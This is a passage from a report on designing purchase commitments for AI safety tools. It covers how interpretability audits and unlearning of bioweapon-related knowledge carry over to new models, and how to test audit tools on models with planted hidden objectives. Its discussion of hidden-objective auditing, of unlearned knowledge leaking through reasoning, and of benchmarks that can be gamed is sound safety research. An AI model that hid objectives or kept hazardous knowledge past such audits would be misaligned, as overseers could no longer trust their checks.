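McDougall and colleagues reused most of the first release's recipe for Gemma 3, including the learning rate, the batch size and the three places in each layer where they trained autoencoders. They changed the sparsity penalty and added the multi-layer tools. They trained the base models' autoencoders from random starting values instead of adapting the ones for Gemma 2. They reduced the amount of training where they could, by starting the chat versions from the base versions and the multi-layer tools from the single-layer ones. Even so, they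 trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Most of the method carried over to the new generation, but all the parts specific to each model had to be trained again.

The work could take more or less than nine months. The technical paper is dated mid-September 2025, three months before the release, and the team may have started late or had other priorities. A seller with $100 million at stake might be quicker. But Google's researchers had easy access to Google's models and computers, and an outside seller may have to wait for both.

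A buyer also can't count on developers to keep publishing such tools. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. An August 2026 copy of Google's *Gemma Scope* page lists the first release for Gemma 2 and the second for Gemma 3. By June 2026, autoencoders for Gemma 4 had appeared under Chanin's name in *Gemma 4 SAEs* on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability data.

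### How a buyer can test for carry-over

Before signing, the buyer can take an existing tool of the kind it wants and ask what the tool's seller would have to do to make it work on a new model. The answers for the methods above are roughly as follows.

| Method | What the seller must refit | What it can keep | What would break the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Weights for each concept and layer | Most labelled texts | The model no longer represents the concept as a direction in its activations |
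| Sparse autoencoder | The dictionary and its labels, for each layer | Training code, settings and texts | The information moves to a place the dictionary doesn't read, such as a recurrent state |
| Circuit tracing | Transcoders for the whole model | Training code and the tracing algorithm | State-space layers replace attention, so there is no attention pattern to hold fixed |
| Agent with stored activations | The stored activations, for each layer | The texts, the agent and its instructions | Similar meanings no longer produce similar activations |

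Circuit tracing carries over only partly to mixture-of-experts models, because a replacement for the feed-forward step would also have to imitate the component that chooses the experts. All four methods also fail if the developer won't give the seller access to activations. Tools that read a model's written reasoning don't need this kind of refitting, but they work only if the model keeps reasoning legibly.

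The buyer can afford a trial, so it shouldn't rely on the seller's description alone. Testers could ask the maker of a tool built for Gemma 2 to refit it to Gemma 3, and then to one of the hybrids with state-space layers. They would record how well the tool worked before and after each refit, how much computing power and storage the refit used, how many weeks it took, and how much of that time went on labelling or waiting for access. The move to Gemma 3 would show the time and resources needed to refit the tool for an ordinary new generation, and the hybrid would show whether the method still works after a change of architecture.

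The trial should also show whether someone other than the maker can do the refit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested published autoencoders for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen model families. The developers of the Qwen set had excluded unusually large activations without specifying the threshold, so the researchers had to try 5, 10 and 20 times the median. A buyer that wants to keep using a tool after its seller is gone needs such settings in writing.

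How much refitting is acceptable depends on which parts of the model the tool reads. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store 8 billion activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which would cost about $2,200 a month at the price above. At the same precision, the 26 million activations that Balasubramanian and Feizi stored would take about a third of a tebibyte, not counting the texts. Refitting the audit tool may cost little if it can find hidden objectives from a single layer. If it has to trace circuits through the whole model, the cost is closer to that of Gemma Scope 2.

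The time a refit takes matters as much as its cost. A tool that takes nine months to refit is always at least nine months behind the newest model. If the per-model component has a half-life of 12 months, the chance that the tool still applies at delivery is at most 59%, below the two-thirds that the seller in the example needs. If the refit takes six weeks, the chance can be as high as 92%.

Refitting costs also raise the chance of payment the seller needs. Suppose three new generations arrive before delivery and the seller spends $2 million on refitting for each, whether or not the tool works. The seller's total outlay rises from $40 million to $46 million, and the chance of payment it needs rises from 67% to 77%. With the same 12-month half-life, it must finish a refit and deliver within about 20 weeks of a new model's release, compared with about 30 weeks if refitting were free. A buyer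 whose trial refit takes longer than that should offer more money, choose a method with a smaller per-model component, or ask for a tool that doesn't need the model's internals.

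## Check whether an unlearning method carries over to a new model

Unlike an interpretability tool, unlearning alters the model. A buyer who paid for the altered model would lose most of the benefit once the developer replaced it, because the successor would still contain the knowledge the buyer wanted removed. The buyer therefore needs software, a collection of texts, and instructions for choosing the settings, so that someone can repeat the unlearning on each new model.

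Suppose the buyer wants an unlearning method for knowledge that helps people make biological weapons. One well-known method dates from 2024, and researchers have since tried it on mixture-of-experts and reasoning models.

### How representation misdirection works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a test that later studies often use. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the material itself, so that the questions could be published. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To check that a model keeps its other knowledge, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

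RMU needs hazardous texts, from which the model should forget, and harmless texts, on which it should behave as before. For biosecurity, the hazardous texts were the research papers behind the test questions, and the harmless texts came from Wikipedia. The seller keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains another copy to minimise a total loss:

forget loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the hazardous texts

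retain loss = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the harmless texts

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

- *M(t)* is the activation that the model in training produces for token *t* at one chosen layer, and *M₀(t)* is the frozen copy's activation for the same token.
- *u* is a random direction of length 1, which the seller draws once and then keeps.
- *c* sets how far along that direction training pushes the activations.
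- α sets how strongly training protects the harmless texts.

The forget loss replaces the model's activations for hazardous text with a meaningless list of numbers. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers then process the text poorly. The retain loss holds the activations for all other text in place. Training changes only the feed-forward steps of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

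The loss doesn't refer to attention, so a seller could probably apply it to a hybrid model that mixes attention and state-space layers. A pure state-space model such as Mamba has no separate feed-forward step, so the seller would have to adjust other weights.

### Which settings depend on the model

Li and colleagues searched for suitable settings for each of three open-weight models. Mixtral, the last of them, is a mixture-of-experts model.

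| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| *c* | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| α | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |
| Biosecurity questions, before and after | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Cybersecurity questions, before and after | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU, before and after | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

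The best value of *c* for Yi-34B was 46 times the best value for Zephyr-7B, so a seller has to search for the settings again for each new model. Li and colleagues tried every layer from the third to the last, and 150, 300 and 500 training batches. On a model with 32 layers, testing every combination of layer and batch count would take 90 runs, and adding four values each of *c* and α would raise that to 1,440. A sensible search would skip most of these runs, but it can still take far more compute than the final run.

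The texts used for unlearning carry over to a new model more easily. Earlier unlearning methods worked poorly without all the relevant training data, which an outside seller would rarely see. RMU worked with texts on the same subject. The choice of texts still affects what else the model loses. When Li and colleagues removed two law subjects from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, its score on econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

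The small changes in MMLU make it hard to see a similar problem with the main test. Yi-34B's score on virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. Because MMLU has 57 subjects, losing 35 points on one lowers an equally weighted average by only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could give approved users, such as virologists, the original model. A buyer who accepts that arrangement can tolerate more damage to neighbouring subjects.

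### Mixture-of-experts models

The Mixtral result suggests that RMU carries over to mixture-of-experts models, but Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found the opposite. They applied RMU and three other unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tuning the settings for each combination of method and model. All four methods reduced the target knowledge, but most also severely damaged general ability, much more than the same methods did in two ordinary models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

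Zhuang and colleagues traced the damage to the routing component, which picks a few experts for each token. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between six and nine of the 64 experts in a layer handled most of the tokens from hazardous texts. As unlearning proceeded, the router sent these tokens to other experts. The forget loss fell largely because training was damaging experts that had never held the hazardous knowledge. Freezing the router did not prevent this, because the router's choice of experts depends on activations from earlier layers, which training had changed.

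Their remedy, SEUF, first runs a sample of the hazardous texts through the model and records which expert the routers select most. Training then alters only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the model's weights. An extra term in the loss penalises the router if it stops selecting that expert. The table gives the share of correct answers with RMU alone and with RMU plus SEUF.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE: target questions | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: target questions | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
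|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |

SEUF recovered most of the lost ability, though on DeepSeek-V2-Lite it left slightly more of the target knowledge in place. SEUF also requires the seller to choose how many experts to alter. In a test with another of the four methods on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the MMLU score was 51.0% after altering one expert and 28.5% after altering three in different layers.

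It is not clear why Mixtral fared so much better in the earlier study. Zhuang and colleagues say that study tested a single method with ad hoc adjustments, whereas their own first tests allowed every weight to change, including the routers. Mixtral also has only eight experts per layer, which may give its routers fewer ways to bypass the right one. A buyer who had tested a procedure on Mixtral alone would have concluded that it worked on mixture-of-experts models. Zhuang and colleagues lacked the computing power to try SEUF on the largest models, and DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than either model in the table.

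### Reasoning models

Unlearning failed in a different way on reasoning models, even though their architecture had not changed. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 8 and 14 billion weights, which are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further to write out their reasoning. A specification that required retesting only after a change of architecture would not have caught this failure.

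RMU still removed the answers, cutting the 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on the target questions from 75.7% to 30.6%. But the reasoning before the answer often still contained the knowledge. Wang, Fan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model to classify each piece of reasoning as irrelevant, adding relevant knowledge, ruling out a wrong option or pointing to the right one. They counted everything except irrelevant reasoning as a leak. After RMU, 31.2% of the larger model's reasoning and 19.7% of the smaller one's still leaked.

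Two simple fixes each left leaks at about 28% on the larger model. One forced the model to begin with an empty reasoning section, and the other penalised words such as "wait" that prompt it to reconsider.

The version that worked, R²MU, extends the loss. It splits each hazardous text into pieces, has the model reason about each piece, and applies the forget loss to that reasoning as well. Another term keeps the activations on worked mathematics problems close to the original model's. The results for the larger model were:

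| | Reasoning that leaks | Target questions correct | Average of three reasoning tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

Without the mathematics term, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. The weight the seller gave that term also mattered. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 lifted the smaller model's score on one mathematics test from 40% to 84%. Wang, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms make the method harder to tune. The method carried over only after researchers had redesigned the loss and added two settings to the search.

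Later work has treated leaks in the reasoning as part of the problem from the start. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for reasoning models as removing the influence of the unwanted data from both the reasoning and the answer. *CiPO* (2026) measures leaks more finely than the four categories above, using a language model to score each piece of reasoning from 0 to 1. Leaks are difficult to measure, however. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) accepts the 2025 findings of leaks but examines how tests of unlearning on reasoning models can be confounded.

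There is little evidence on current models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new method with RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B. The new method leaves less target knowledge and slightly more general ability than RMU. But neither model is a mixture-of-experts or reasoning model, and both were at least two years old when the paper came out. A seller could cite the result as current research, but the buyer would learn almost nothing from it about the models in use at delivery.

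### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep the knowledge out of the model by removing texts about it from the data before training. This filtering works on text, so it doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 hazardous papers in the WMDP collection, then searched every training document for these terms. The search took very little computation and cleared about 92% of the documents for training, because they contained fewer than two of the terms. In one version, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled texts read the rest and removed those it judged hazardous. A stricter version removed all of the rest.

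O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. Attempts to restore unlearned knowledge sometimes succeed, but the filtered models withstood them more than ten times as long as models treated only after training.

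Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this, and combining the two methods gave the best protection overall. A buyer may therefore want both a filter and an unlearning procedure, though the unlearning procedure would still need refitting to every model.

The filter is cheap to run. It took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is less than 1% of the computing power used for training. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about $7,200. At the same cost per token, filtering the data for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $200,000, which is small next to the cost of training such a model.

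Only the developer can filter the training data, and only before training. OpenAI went about 14 months between fully retrained base models, so a filter finished just after one of them would not have affected a new base model until the next. A developer may also add texts later, such as reasoning written by another model, and would have to filter those too. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for both of their training stages because a filter on the first would not catch hazardous documents in the second.

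The buyer would also find it hard to check the work. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering by 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. To measure how much ability a model loses through filtering, testers need a second model trained on the unfiltered data, and nobody will train a $100 million model twice for a test. The buyer could instead pay the seller for a filter that works on small models, which testers can train themselves, and make a separate agreement with developers to use it. Tests on small models may miss problems that appear in large ones, but the buyer would at least be paying for something the seller controls.

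### What the specification should ask for

For unlearning, the specification should require a procedure that someone other than the seller can run on a model the seller has not seen. The seller should deliver the texts, the software and the method for choosing settings, because the settings that worked on its own test models are of little use by themselves.

The limits on leftover knowledge and lost ability need to mean the same thing on different models. A fixed score doesn't: 35% on the target questions is a large drop for Yi-34B and a small one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which started at 38%. The buyer can instead compare each score with the 25% that guessing would earn:

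leftover knowledge = (target score after − 25) ÷ (target score before − 25)

lost ability = (MMLU score before − MMLU score after) ÷ (MMLU score before − 25)

Applied to the results above, with biosecurity as the target for the first three models, these give:

| Model and method | Leftover knowledge | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 16% | 3% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral, RMU | 18% | 3% |
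| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU | 7% | 70% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU with SEUF | 2% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU | 2% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU with SEUF | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, RMU | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, R²MU | 11% | 10% |

A buyer who relied on the best results of early 2024 might have set limits of 20% for leftover knowledge and 5% for lost ability. RMU meets both limits on all three of the first models, but every later row fails, including those for methods that researchers had adapted to the new designs. The comparison is rough because the rows come from separate studies, and a model that starts near 25% has so little to forget that one point greatly changes the share of knowledge left.

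The buyer should base the limits on what it can tolerate. If it would accept only a 5% loss, those refusals are correct, and sellers should know that the target is hard. But if it just copied the best published figures, it would be refusing tools it might have wanted. With limits of 30% and 20%, for example, both SEUF rows pass, while RMU alone still fails on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Plain RMU on the reasoning model also passes at 30% and 20%, although nearly a third of that model's reasoning leaks and its reasoning scores fell by 17 points. The specification therefore needs a separate limit on leaks in the reasoning, perhaps 5% of the test questions, and another on lost reasoning ability. It also needs a limit for each subject close to the target, such as virology, because damage there doesn't show in the average. Testers would need the model's full reasoning to check for leaks,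 and a developer might not share it with outsiders.

Multiple-choice scores are a weak basis for the limit on leftover knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, so a model that knew nothing about the subject could appear to have kept a good deal of knowledge. They reduced the problem by keeping only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and by testing answers one at a time.

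Published work gives no firm figure for the cost of refitting. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as efficient because it changes few layers, while *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it as expensive because it has to train on both sets of texts. A buyer can't estimate from either description what a full search for settings would cost on a large model, so the specification should cap the total, including failed runs, in chip-hours or dollars.

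A buyer can work out the cost cap from the number of models it wants to cover. Covering ten new models a year for three years would add $60 million to the $100 million promise at $2 million per model, or $6 million at $200,000 per model. The time limit depends on how long models stay on sale. If refitting takes three months and a model is on sale for 14, the developer must either delay the launch or sell the unaltered model for about a fifth of that time. A limit of two or three weeks would avoid most of this problem, but it would rule out any procedure that needs researchers to redesign the loss for each new kind of model.

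## Choose what the specification names and how the tool is tested

A limit on refitting time only helps if the specification lets the seller refit the tool, and some wording doesn't. The buyer can name a technique, an architecture, the kind of access the tool will have to a model, or only the result the tool must achieve. Narrow wording is easier to check but becomes outdated sooner as models change.

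### Design and performance specifications

Government buyers face a similar choice when they order engines and aircraft parts. The Defense Standardization Program, which manages specifications for the US Department of Defense, defines a performance specification as one that states the required results and how to verify them, but not how to achieve them. A performance specification also covers the conditions in which the product must work and what it must connect to. A design specification, which the department calls a detail specification, prescribes materials, parts or processes.

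A performance specification for an engine can require it to run on a particular fuel, because that concerns how the engine works with something outside it. The specification can't require the engine to be made of certain materials. Similarly, the buyer of an audit tool can specify whether the tool will receive a model's weights or only its written answers, without telling the seller what to do with them.

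In US federal purchasing, FAR's *Subpart 11.1* ranks performance specifications above detailed design documents. It also forbids agencies to require a feature peculiar to one manufacturer unless the feature is essential and research shows that other products can't meet the need. *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite awaiting formal rule-making, tells agencies not to dictate detailed design solutions prematurely, and lets them label performance levels as targets instead of fixed minimums. Using targets would be a mistake in an advance purchase commitment, because a seller risking $40 million needs to know which score earns the payment.

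Performance specifications sometimes require more testing than detail specifications, according to *Comparison of Performance and Detail Specification Content*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US national laboratory. They also make it more important to inspect the first unit, because sellers are more likely to try something innovative.

### Four ways to word the requirement

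For the audit tool in the example, a clause that names a technique might read:

> The buyer will pay for a sparse autoencoder whose features identify at least eight of ten objectives that testers have planted in Model A.

The seller knows exactly what to build, so *p*, its chance of being paid for a working tool, stays high. But the clause can lead to both errors. The buyer must pay even if nobody runs Model A any more, and must refuse a better tool of another kind, such as the agent that searches stored activations.

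A clause that names an architecture is a little broader:

> The buyer will pay for a tool that finds at least eight of ten planted objectives in a transformer that the testers choose.

The search agent now qualifies. The main danger is that the buyer pays for an outdated tool because the clause still holds after developers have moved to another architecture. People would also disagree about whether hybrid models such as Granite 4.0 count as transformers. And naming the architecture doesn't cover changes in training, like the one that let reasoning models leak unlearned knowledge.

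The buyer can instead state what the tool will have to work with:

The buyer will pay for a tool that finds at least eight of ten planted objectives when testers give it a model's weights and let it record the model's activations. The testers will not give it a copy of the model from before the objectives were planted.

With this wording, the buyer could pay for a tool that can't audit closed models, because their developers don't hand over weights. If the clause allowed only text, the buyer would reject every tool that reads a model's internals, including tools a developer could use on its own models. The choice should therefore depend on who will run the tool after delivery.

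The clause's second sentence is more important than it may seem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that interpretability methods generally did best when they could compare a model with a reference copy that lacked the planted behaviour. Testers always have such a copy because they planted the behaviour themselves. Someone auditing a new commercial model often has nothing comparable, so a tool that depended on the copy could pass the test and then fail in use.

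The broadest wording names only a result:

> The buyer will pay for a tool that finds at least eight of ten planted objectives in each model on a panel. Twelve weeks before the test, testers will choose the panel from the language models most widely used at that time. The seller may spend up to four weeks and $200,000 of computing power refitting the tool to each model.

This best protects the buyer from paying for an outdated tool, but it moves the risk of change to the seller. The seller can refit for ordinary new models during the 12 weeks, but probably couldn't redesign its method in that time if the architecture had changed. Suppose, as before, that the method has a 90% chance of surviving ordinary replacement and that a jump in architecture has a 75% chance of breaking it. If the chance of a jump before delivery is 28%, *p* is about 71% and the project is just worth starting. If it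 is 49%, *p* falls to 57%, and the buyer would have to promise about $117 million for the seller to break even. The extra $17 million is roughly what the buyer would pay to avoid having to guess the architecture.

A buyer can specify both a required result and a form of access, as an engine buyer specifies both thrust and fuel type. The seller then knows what it will have to work with, and the buyer doesn't depend on any one method.

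### Who supplies the models

Testers try the tool on a set of models called the reference panel. The buyer can't name models that don't exist yet, so it has to write a rule for picking them. A rule that picks the models "in widest use" is sensible only if somebody outside the developers can count users. The buyer also has to decide how many of the panel's models the tool must pass on, much as the pneumococcal vaccine profile set a minimum of 60% for strain coverage. Finally, it has to decide who may change the panel if the rule stops making sense.

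Testers can prepare open-weight models themselves, but for closed models they need the developer's help to plant objectives and record activations. OpenAI's decision to end self-serve fine-tuning shows how quickly such access can disappear. The buyer therefore needs signed agreements with developers when it signs with sellers. It should also say what happens if a developer withdraws, for example that testers will substitute the highest-scoring open-weight model. Otherwise a seller could lose $100 million because of a dispute it has no part in.

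A developer that plants the objectives knows what the tool should find, and it may be selling a rival tool or worry about what a good one would find. Having independent testers work on the developer's computers would be safer. Testing only on open-weight models avoids the problem and costs less, but it may miss design changes that exist only in closed models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already handles some of the practical problems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adjusts its software on a small development set of tasks, then scores the model on a separate, larger test set. It runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which usually takes at least one to two weeks, including reruns and human review. For open-source models, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data, so that its private tasks don't leak. A buyer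 could copy the split between development and test sets by giving each seller a few practice models along with the answers.

With 12 weeks' notice, the buyer also risks testing a tool that no longer applies to the newest models. If a tool fitted to particular models has a half-life of 12 months, the chance of this on the day of the test is 15%. A shorter notice period would reduce that chance but might leave too little time for the refits.

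### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows whether a commercial model has a hidden objective, so nobody could mark a tool's answer about it right or wrong. The test therefore uses copies with planted objectives, which researchers call model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which teams used sparse autoencoders, among other methods, to uncover an objective that other researchers had planted. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, also uses planted behaviours.

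Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily a tool finds it. They made 61 models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Some models learned from example answers, some from invented documents that mentioned the quirk, and some from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. In one method, "integrated DPO", they put the quirk into the data for a training stage that OLMo's developers had used, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

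They made another 96 models by distillation, in which a clean model of the other design learns from the answers of a model with the quirk. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A tool's success therefore couldn't depend simply on how obvious the behaviour was.

The figures below are for activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator used the oracle's answers to guess the quirk, which it hadn't been told.

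| How the model got the quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained by DPO | 5.6% |

On these averages, a tool could look seven times as good on one panel of models as on another, even though the models on both panels had their quirks to a similar degree. If testers planted 100 quirks by direct training, the tool would find about 41. If they planted half of them by distillation instead, it would find about 29. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

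Szablewski and colleagues also found no simple rule for making a test harder. Mixing unrelated data into the training reduced the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. The ranking of training methods sometimes changed when they switched from OLMo to Gemma. Even regenerating the submarine data with a language model made the quirk harder to find.

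The models in this study had about a billion weights each, and a fondness for Italian food is a long way from deception. Larger models with real hidden objectives might be easier or harder to audit. But a buyer has no reason to assume that its own planting method is the representative one. The specification should require several methods, include integrated training where the developer will allow it, and report results separately for each. Distillation from a DPO-trained model is a cheap way to add hard cases. A clause could say:

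> Testers will plant objectives by at least four training methods, including distillation. No method will account for more than a third of the cases, and the tool must find at least half of the cases planted by each method.

The last condition stops a tool from passing on easy cases alone. Based on the study's figures, no activation oracle would come close to meeting it, so the buyer should test existing tools on a trial panel before setting the number.

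### How far a score can be trusted

A buyer whose specification named sparse autoencoders might cite SAEBench, the standard set of tests for them, instead of planting anything. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests. One check was to run each test five times on the same Gemma 2 autoencoder, changing only the random numbers the test used. The last column gives how far apart two single scores must be for a buyer to be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise, about 3.93 times the standard deviation.

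| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | How accurately a few features classify texts | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a feature's label predicts when the feature is active | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | Whether removing features removes a bias | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
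| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether removing features affects only the intended concept | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On the last test, one seller could score 0.12 and another 0.06 with equally good tools. Repeating the test and averaging would reduce this noise. Two of the six tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, had a worse fault. Their scores fell during training at some settings, so a seller could have raised its score by delivering a less fully trained tool. Chanin advises against using either test to judge autoencoders.

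The remaining tests still had trouble separating similar tools. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants from each other despite random variation, and four of those measured only how well the autoencoder reconstructed activations. On several others, each of the three training runs ranked a different variant first. The most dependable test of meaning, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets, while an older version used five.

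The audit tool's test has the same weakness if it uses only ten planted objectives. If a tool finds 80% of such objectives in the long run, and each case is an independent trial, it has a 68% chance of finding at least eight of ten. That is barely more than the two-thirds chance the seller needs before it starts work, and leaves no room for any other risk. A tool that finds only 60% still has a 17% chance of passing. With 100 objectives and a pass mark of 75, the better tool passes 91% of the time and the worse one almost never. Planting 100 objectives costs more, but far less than wrongly paying $100 million.

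The test also needs copies with no planted objective, because otherwise a tool that reported every common hidden objective would do very well. Testers could require the tool to report no hidden objective in at least 18 of 20 clean copies.

### Tests go out of date too

A buyer might choose its panel with the rule "the five models with the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified". This benchmark consists of 500 real software problems that engineers checked by hand, and it became a common way to compare coding ability after August 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

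OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests were too narrow. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution with another function name failed. Other tests were too wide and checked for work that wasn't in the description. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%.

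Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of particular problems or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also marks the benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of its tests accepted incomplete work, which in a purchase commitment would mean paying for a tool that doesn't do the job. A buyer that signed in 2025 for delivery in 2028 would have seen both its benchmark and the recommended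 replacement discredited well before the test.

METR's task suite became outdated for another reason, which is that models became too capable for it to measure reliably. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite was expanded in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The expanded suite still had no tasks over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). On 8 May, just over three months after the expansion, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

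*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further update that METR published in November. Its full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A buyer shouldn't count on AI models to write replacement tests by the time of delivery.

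A specification that cites a benchmark fixed at signing can lose its meaning before a seller has time to build anything. Choosing the panel of test models by use instead of benchmark score avoids part of this problem. Planted objectives can also become outdated, because new models may hide objectives in ways that the old planting methods don't reproduce. But testers can plant new objectives in each new model, which is easier than writing and checking hundreds of new software problems.

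### A prize that its field overtook

A requirement can also become too easy to be worth paying for. In 2006, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large prize competitions, offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes within 30 days, with at most one error per million base pairs and at a cost of $10,000 or less per genome. It cancelled the competition, called the Archon Genomics XPRIZE, in 2013.

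Peter Diamandis, who then led the foundation, explained the decision in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation*. Companies could by then sequence a genome in a few days for less than $5,000, and this progress had happened independently of the competition. At that price, 100 genomes cost under $500,000, so a $10 million prize on the original terms would have paid at least 20 times the market rate.

XPRIZE had already lowered the competition's cost limit once, from $10,000 to $1,000 per genome, although it says that it cancelled the competition rather than change the goal. The limit was $1,000 when the Wyss Institute at Harvard entered. Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* reports that only two teams joined after recruitment on the revised terms began in 2011. Diamandis wrote that companies were "moving quickly towards" the prize's goals, which fits the $1,000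 limit better than the $10,000 one.

XPRIZE could return the $10 million to its sponsors because it hadn't yet signed agreements with the teams. A buyer with a binding purchase commitment couldn't do that, so it has to deal with the possibility in the original wording, for example:

> The tool must also find at least 15 more of the 100 planted objectives than the best method available free of charge 12 weeks before the test.

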